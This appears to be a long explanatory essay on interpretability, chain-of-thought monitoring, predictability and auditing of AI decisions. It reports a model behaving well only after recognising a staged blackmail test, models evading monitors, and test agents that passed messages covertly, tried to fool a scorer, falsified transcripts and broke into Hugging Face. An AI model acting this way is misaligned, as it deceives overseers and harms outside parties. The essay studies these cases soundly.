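The evidence from circuit tracing is strongest when an intervention changes the model's output as the diagram predicts, as with Texas and California. Such a result shows that a particular internal step affected a particular answer. It doesn't show that this step was the only cause, because the replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and the diagram covers only a small part of what happens. The researchers make up the difference between the two models with "error nodes", which they cannot interpret.

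The method also doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another. So Lindsey and colleagues could show that the model worked backwards from the suggested cosine, but not why it used the suggestion.

The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. In the cosine example, they also had a good idea of what to look for. A bank that traced its refusal of our applicant might get no usable diagram. Even if it got one that showed no sign of the manager's note, it could not conclude that the note had played no part.

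### What a model can report about itself

Addition is a case where the model's report is wrong, but that does not mean that all its reports are. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens that Sandmann and colleagues used on the chess network. Instead of feeding a middle layer's activations straight into the output stage, it first estimates how the layers in between would transform them:

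J = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in this layer's activations)

If a tiny increase in one activation changes a final activation by three times as much in one text and by the same amount in another, the average ratio is 2. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts so that J captures what an activation generally makes the model likely to write, now or later, and not just its effect in one sentence. The lens turns the model's activity at a given point into a ranked list of words.

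When researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list of active patterns just before the model wrote the word. When they replaced the Soccer pattern with an equally strong Rugby pattern, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. In another experiment, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity and asked what it detected. When they added the pattern for "lightning", it reported lightning. It named the implanted concept in most trials.

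Some of this follows from the lens's design, because it is built to find patterns that make the model write particular words. Better evidence comes from splitting the model's full representation of a concept into the part the lens picks up and the rest. The part the lens picks up accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest at the same strength. Most of the information about a concept therefore seems to be in a form that the model can't easily report.

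Information that a model can't report can still affect its output. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment with a passage in Spanish. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part the model can report on, the model said the passage was in French. When asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

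These experiments show that a model can often report which concept is active, but such a report does not explain why the model reached a decision. A bank's model might correctly report that it had registered the manager's note and still be wrong about whether the note led to the refusal. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues expect it to capture the reportable part only approximately.

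Reading a model's internal activity can reveal influences that its text leaves out. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive, and it never did. But the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognising that it was being tested, which an evaluator who saw only the output would not have known.

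### Why the written reasoning is still worth reading

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model interpretable, and that anyone who uses one as an explanation should report a separate check of its faithfulness. They still recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. These positions are consistent because monitoring requires less than explanation does. Someone who watches an AI agent for fraud needs only text that gives some warning when fraud is likely, not a complete account of the agent's reasoning. Investigators can use the same text after an incident.

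The best argument for expecting such warnings is that a model needs to write things down to solve hard problems. Most language models pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so they can do only a limited amount of computation before writing the next one. A longer calculation has to continue through the text, as a person might do a long multiplication on paper. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, two studies from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by inserting an error into the chain of thought, as in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. A model that still gives its original answer has bypassed those steps.

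A model's written reasoning may be a poor guide to why it refused a loan in a simple case, since it could easily reach that decision without writing any. The reasoning is more likely to be reliable when an agent is planning a fraud that takes forty steps.

OpenAI says that reading chains of thought has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour in its models, Gizmodo reports. Gema and colleagues measured how much chains of thought help a monitor detect a subtler behaviour, tailoring answers to the user. They had GPT-5.6-Luna score transcripts for tailoring, and measured accuracy as the chance that a tailored answer scores higher than an untailored one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. With the chain of thought, GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy was 0.71 to 0.73. Without it, accuracy was at most 0.019 lower when the user's preference was in their message, and there was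 no clear difference when the preference came through a tool. The chain of thought improved the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker monitor, by 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition. For this task, then, most of what the monitors could detect was already visible in the answers.

### What makes it less useful

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports. Training is one threat to it, because a model rewarded only for its final result can learn a shortcut without learning to mention it. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

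Korbak and colleagues also warned that a model might change what it writes if it knows that someone is monitoring it. In one version of their test, Gema and colleagues told the models that they were being monitored and found only small, inconsistent effects. That is mildly reassuring, but the models had not been trained against a monitor, and the test used only one such message.

A more capable model may also be better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This conclusion is based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

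Finally, developers can move more of the computation out of the text. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each token. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

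## Can anyone predict what an AI system will decide?

People who cannot find out why a system makes its decisions may still be able to predict them. Their accuracy depends on what they want to predict. A loan applicant wants to predict the exact output, in this case whether the bank's model will refuse her. The bank's managers care more about the quality of the results, such as the share of approved borrowers who will repay. A regulator also wants to know where the model will fail, for instance whether it misjudges people who have just moved to the country. The bank might forecast the repayment rate across 10,000 loans to within a percentage point and still not know which applicants the model has misjudged.

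### Being sure who will win

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, describes a weak chess player who watches Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play a lesser grandmaster and tries to guess each move. The weak player can only guess the best move he can find, so in any given position he would make the same guess for either player. Yet he is confident that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky treats this confidence as a testable prediction that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as wins for Kasparov. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know can predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict the turns. He only needs to know that his friend wants to get him there and knows the way.

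A weak chess player cannot predict all of Kasparov's moves because doing so would require playing as well as Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this argument about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so its programmers could no longer predict its play once they had made it better than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification "without machine aid", since a programmer with a second copy of Deep Blue could run it to get the moves. The argument also applies only to predicting *every* move, and even a beginner can often foresee that a program will recapture a queen.

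Predicting a chess player's individual moves isn't enough to predict the result of the game, as an imaginary player called RandomBlue shows. Before each turn, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue would choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but RandomBlue is much weaker. If you give blunders a total probability of 2% in each position, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. Arbital also points out that if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, the move is probably as bad as it looks.

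A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that there is nothing strange about this, since anyone can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without knowing when the heating will switch on. That seems right, and such a prediction needs little understanding. The observer only has to know the system's goal and have evidence, such as a track record, that the system can reach it. Unpredictable moves alone are not evidence of skill. As a reader of *expected creative surprises* noted, you can't predict the moves of an opponent who plays at random either, but you can be fairly sure of beating him.

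The prediction also fails if the track record is misleading. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's games looked evenly matched to human players but ended in wins for the program. Yudkowsky wrote the piece after game 2 and later added a note that AlphaGo's loss in game 4, where it misjudged its position, had at least partly invalidated it.

Some predictions rest on the limits of what a system can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine every move a chess program might play but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. People can't be as sure about AI agents that have access to other computer systems, and some of these agents acted without authorisation in 2026.

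### What a rating predicts

Elo ratings put a number on the belief that one player will beat another. If the first player's rating is D points above the second's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a rating gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91% of the available points. A draw counts as half a point, so over 100 games the stronger player might win 91 and lose 9, or win 82 and draw 18. The formula includes no information about the board, so it cannot rank moves or show which games the stronger player will fail to win.

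Forecasting moves requires much more information. *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) describes a model that gives a probability to every move a human player could make, using the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and a few numbers that describe the player's skill. This is consistent with the stronger-player argument, because the forecaster has help from programs stronger than the player. Such a model is still easy to get wrong. An expanded version fitted the data much more sharply but gave almost no probability to some moves that people had played.

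### Why the same question can get different answers

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, but it can still be unpredictable in practice, because running it may be the quickest way to find out what it will do. Tiny differences in the input can also grow into large differences in the output. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* uses an idealised table on which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. If each bounce multiplied an error in the ball's direction by five (an invented figure), an error of a millionth of a degree would grow to about ten degrees after ten bounces.

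Developers usually add randomness to a language model's output on purpose. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the bank's model gives "refuse" 60% and "approve" 40%. If the bank ran the same application five times, it would have about a 9% chance of getting the same answer every time. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, "refuse" would get 69%. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

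A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, which in theory removes the randomness. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, according to the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

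The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

The order changes because servers process requests from many users together in batches, and batch size affects how the software splits up long sums. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests. Users cannot predict the variation because they cannot see or control other people's requests, but an operator who had recorded every batch could in principle reproduce it.

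Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, also trace the variation to rounding, but attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the scheduling explanation, because repeating the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results. The disagreement doesn't affect Yuan and colleagues' measurements. They ran four fairly small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For the two non-reasoning models, it was under 2 points. The reasoning model's standard deviation was only about 1 point on a larger set of mathematics problems, so part of the instability on AIME'24 came from the small number of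 problems.

Rounding changes the text only where the two leading tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Reasoning models often have such close ties, and their long outputs give rounding more chances to change a token. If rounding changed one token in 1,000, a 100-token answer would have about a 10% chance of diverging, and a 5,000-token chain of thought would have about a 99% chance. A bank that let a model reason at length about each application could therefore get different decisions on the same file, even at temperature 0.

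Engineers can remove much of this variation. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the variation on AIME'24 practically disappeared. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software was slower than the standard software, taking 42 seconds instead of 26. Different chip models, driver versions and library updates can still cause variation, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), so some of a bank's borderline decisions might change when it upgrades its servers.

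Exact repetition is also useful for checking whether a provider has replaced a model with a cheaper or less precise version, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites work that does this by comparing the provider's outputs. But repeatable decisions are not necessarily predictable. A bank with perfectly repeatable software would refuse our applicant twice for the same file, but she still could not have known this before the first refusal.

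### How a superhuman Go program loses to a bad player

Predicting failure is harder still, because a system with an excellent record can have a serious weakness that the record doesn't show. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo. The adversaries learned by playing KataGo, starting with earlier, weaker versions. To choose moves, they used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. In effect, they had the machine aid that the stronger-player argument rules out.

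Their first adversary won almost on a technicality, because KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which found a weakness in its actual play. This adversary gets KataGo to build a chain of stones in a ring around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to respond to the danger in time, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

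The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives the second adversary's win rate as 97.3% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits (simulations) per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at this setting. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts learned the adversary's strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help, and the strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

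Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. This breaks an assumption behind Elo ratings, that one number per player is enough to forecast any match. A 97% score against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above it, and KataGo is far above any human. The formula would therefore give an amateur almost no chance against the adversary, when the amateur should expect to win.

KataGo's strong average play hid the weakness because the dangerous positions rarely come up in ordinary games. KataGo trained by playing against itself, and a copy of KataGo has no particular tendency to set this trap. Suppose a dangerous ring appeared in one ordinary game in 10,000 (an invented figure) and KataGo lost every such game. Its win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But an opponent who can produce a ring in almost every game will win almost every game. An average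 predicts performance only on a similar mix of cases, and an opponent can change the mix.

### Three defences that failed

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the weakness, and new adversaries beat them all.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, adding ring positions to the program's training. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

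For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, exposing KataGo to a series of attacks. The final version of KataGo usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits.

The third defence was a new network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and this might have made large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too. They now think self-play is a likely cause, because training only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. They inferred this from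 ruling out the network design and did not test it directly.

According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, attacks on the two versions defended with extra training took more computing power to find than attacks on the undefended program. Failures also became more predictable in a general way, since most of the successful new attacks again used a ring, but nobody could predict which kind of ring would work. The variants look much alike to humans, who can easily defend against all of them, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over to the next. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't establish whether later versions share the weakness.

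### Forecasting a language model's mistakes

The Elo curve can also describe how a language model answers questions, if each question is treated as an opponent whose rating is its difficulty. A model rated 400 points above a question should answer it correctly about 91% of the time, and a model rated 200 points below it about 24% of the time. But a single rating would hide whether a model is good at law and poor at arithmetic or the reverse. A forecaster would do better to rate each ability separately and estimate how much of each a question requires.

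Predictions based on a task's difficulty have to use its difficulty for the model, and human intuition can be a poor guide to that. A model that has answered a hard question may fail on easier ones, which a person usually would not. For example, a Go program able to beat professionals can mishandle a ring of stones that amateurs handle easily. So a loan officer who has seen the bank's model analyse a complicated set of accounts correctly should not conclude that it will read a simple payslip correctly.

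A few correct answers are weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that is wrong one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting ten test questions right. Even after 300 correct decisions, the bank could not rule out an error rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would get all 300 right about 5% of the time. These calculations apply to future decisions only if future applicants resemble the ones in the test. If brokers discover that a certain phrase in an applicant's letter makes approval more likely, they will tell their clients to use it, and the error rate could rise even though nobody has changed the model.

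## Can a decision be audited if nobody understands it?

A decision that nobody understands can still be partly audited, because an auditor can check a system against many standards without knowing why it decides as it does. An auditor of a bank's credit model could test its outcomes, for example whether equally creditworthy people from two neighbourhoods get loans equally often. She could also test the process, such as whether the bank used the version of the model it had approved and gave it correct data. Or she could examine the model's inner workings for a part of the network that uses postcode as a stand-in for race. These tests need different kinds of access, and the company under audit often decides how much to give.

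### What the auditor is allowed to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds of access (the bank examples are added here):

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Freedom to choose inputs and see the outputs | Resubmit an application with one detail changed |
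| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | See how close a refusal came to being an approval |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and permission to train the model further | Probe the network for a stand-in for race |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Check whose past loans the model learned from |

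An auditor who only wants to compare refusal rates needs none of these, just a record of the decisions and each applicant's group. Black-box access also lets her test cases that never occurred, for example by submitting the same application with two different postcodes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. It also claims that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A language model may also behave well because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in the blackmail scenario.

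Black-box testing also misses rare failures, because nobody can try every input. Suppose a phrase in an applicant's letter guarantees approval, through a quirk of training or because someone planted it. The auditor could submit 10,000 ordinary letters without finding it. With white-box access, she could use gradients to search for such phrases much more efficiently. She could also train the model a little further to see whether behaviour its developer had suppressed comes back.

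But the auditor can't tell from the weights what the training data left out. If the bank's loan officers used to refuse good applicants from one neighbourhood, the data contain few repaid loans from there, and the model may have learned to refuse such applicants too. To check, she would need outside-the-box access, which here means the data and an account of how the bank collected them.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run any analysis they like through a remote connection that does not let them copy the weights, or can work in a secure room under legal duties like those in other audited industries. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Google is partly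 right about neural networks, since auditors can learn little from the code about the rule that training produced. But this is a reason to give auditors the weights and the data rather than limit them to testing outputs.

Many calls for audits do not specify what access the auditor should have. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit to disclose the auditor's access and methods. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a finding of "no problems" followed a thorough search or a few hours of asking the system questions.

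### An outcome test, and what it leaves open

Suppose an employer's screening tool passes 30% of men and 20% of women on to an interview. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67

Under the four-fifths rule, long used in US employment, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to pass 24% of women. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the federal agency that applies it has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

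The ratio shows a gap worth investigating. Anyone with the records can calculate it, whether a neural network or a list of three rules made the decisions. But it does not show whether the gap is more than chance. If 100 men and 100 women apply and each applicant has a 25% chance of passing, the two pass rates will differ by ten points or more about one time in eight. With 1,000 of each, a gap that large would almost never occur.

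The ratio also doesn't show what causes a real gap. Suppose the employer uses the tool for two jobs, and it passes 40% of applicants for the first and 10% for the second, regardless of sex. If two-thirds of the men but only one-third of the women apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the tool passes 30% of men and 20% of women overall. The gap comes from which job men and women applied for. Combining the jobs can also hide bias, because a tool that favours men for one job and women for the other can produce similar overall rates for both sexes.

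A good ratio doesn't prove that a tool is good either, because a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. A woman the tool rejected also can't learn anything about her own case from the ratio.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

An applicant may worry only that the bank made up a rule for her. The bank could dispel that worry by publishing its rule, but it may want to keep the rule secret from competitors or from people who would game it. In 2017 Kroll and colleagues proposed using two cryptographic tools to prove that one fixed rule applied to everybody, without revealing the rule.

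The first is a commitment, a kind of sealed envelope. Before it takes any applications, the bank publishes

c = H(rule, r)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can recover the text from the string or find a second text that gives the same string. The bank therefore cannot swap its rule later, because a different rule would not match c. The bank also keeps r, a long random number, secret. Without r, a competitor could run plausible sets of weights through H until one gave c.

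The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, are different colours. She holds them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you tell her which she did. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend has excellent reason to believe that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

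For an applicant with file x who received decision y, the bank proves the statement

"We know a rule and a number r such that H(rule, r) = c and rule(x) = y."

She can check the proof against the published c without seeing the rule or r. Every other applicant checks against the same c, so they all know that the same rule decided their cases.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) cites Kroll and colleagues on "procedural regularity", meaning that decisions follow an announced set of rules, consistently applied. This protects against favouritism, but a bank could announce a rule that refuses everyone from one neighbourhood and apply it consistently. To rule that out, the bank would also have to prove, for example, that changing only the postcode doesn't change the decision. That proof would still hold if the applicant's file contained a stranger's missed payments,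 so the applicant has to be able to see the file and correct it.

Randomness creates another loophole. If a language model has a 40% chance of approving an application each time it runs, a bank that wanted to help a friend could run his file up to five times and have a 92% chance of getting an approval. So the bank has to commit in advance to the random numbers as well as to the rule. The proofs also take more computing power for larger models, so they are much easier to produce for a small scoring formula than for a large network. Even with a flawless proof, a refused applicant learns only that the bank applied the same rule to her as to everybody else, not why she was refused under it.

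### What happened when New York made audits compulsory

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use one only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

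Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13, which is under 5% in each case. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city counts a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. If recruiters read CVs alongside a tool's scores, their employer can decide that the scores are not the most important factor and publish nothing. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a firm that publishes nothing has no tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law, a situation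 Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public register that they knew of. Some employers had also replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. They note that the 13 distinct reports in Wright and colleagues' study contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8.

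This is weaker evidence of fair hiring than it seems. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and lawfully keep using the tool. But an employer with a ratio that low has an obvious motive to conclude that the law doesn't cover it, so the published audits may come disproportionately from firms with good results.

Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but also rejects 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women would be 27 out of 150, or 18%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once they accounted for missing data.

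For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, and it does not have to test the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 16 of them are men, 4% of the women and 16% of the men get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

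The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The review, published in December 2025, judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. The most detailed figures come from a weaker source, a company blog titled *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Among 32 companies, the department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. Only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to *NY State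 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out such bias audits itself.

The city has a similar difficulty with its own systems. City & State (2026) reports that a separate state audit noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. An agency that reports no tools may not have any, or it may have failed to report them. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools.

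These failures have little to do with opacity. An impact ratio takes a few lines of arithmetic, so New York could have required one for any tool, however opaque, but the city couldn't find the tools.

### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Impact ratios suit systems that make the same kind of decision thousands of times, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks with access to other software, may do something only once. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

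The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but they shared a store of software packages, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages there in the names of folders. Others answered, and within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining a flag by other means, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board had joined the attack.

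METR could establish this because it could compare a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, with about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

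In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agent had falsified the record to make it look as if one command had run when another had. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read everything themselves and gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes. For example, when an agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, the model's summary did not make clear that the label was deceptive. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if its AI analysts had lied.

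### How much the motive depends on honest reasoning

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag each agent with one or more motives. They tagged 97 for interest in the scorer, 89 for interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 for interest in helping their peers. The analysts judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the tags carefully and says these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

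The tags record only what the agents wrote, and the experiments with planted hints showed that language models often leave out what influenced them. Still, there are some reasons to trust the written reasoning here. The agents wrote freely that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not look at it. They were also planning over many steps, which is when a model is most likely to need its written reasoning.

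The main finding also has support outside the agents' private reasoning. The agents had been working on ways to fool the scorer for two days before the attack, and they assigned and reported that work in hundreds of messages, which other agents acted on. An answer key would have been of limited use to them, because they could already generate their flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Even if much of the written reasoning were unreliable, it would still be likely that the attack grew out of the effort to cheat the test.

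The 60–30 split is much less reliable. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent might therefore have joined because hundreds of others had, and then written down a reason that sounded relevant to its task. METR's negative findings are even less reliable. It found that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from humans, but an agent could have had that motive without writing it down.

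Reruns could have tested the motive more directly. Curiosity about the scorer would be a good explanation if agents given the scorer's code stopped attacking Hugging Face, but not if they continued. However, OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved after the incident. The investigators had a large quantity of records, but they could not query that model, which even black-box access would have allowed.

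OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at around $400,000. METR admits that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter summary with the same title, calls OpenAI's sharing of transcripts and access to staff an excellent precedent. However, a reader of the copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the kind of access the US transport safety board gets after a crash, required by law if companies won't agree to it.

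Those positions are compatible, since an investigation can be better than none and still fall short of what the public needs. METR itself wants later investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. That could take weeks or months and would require outside-the-box access to the training process, which was beyond the scope of the August investigation.

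### Who holds the records?

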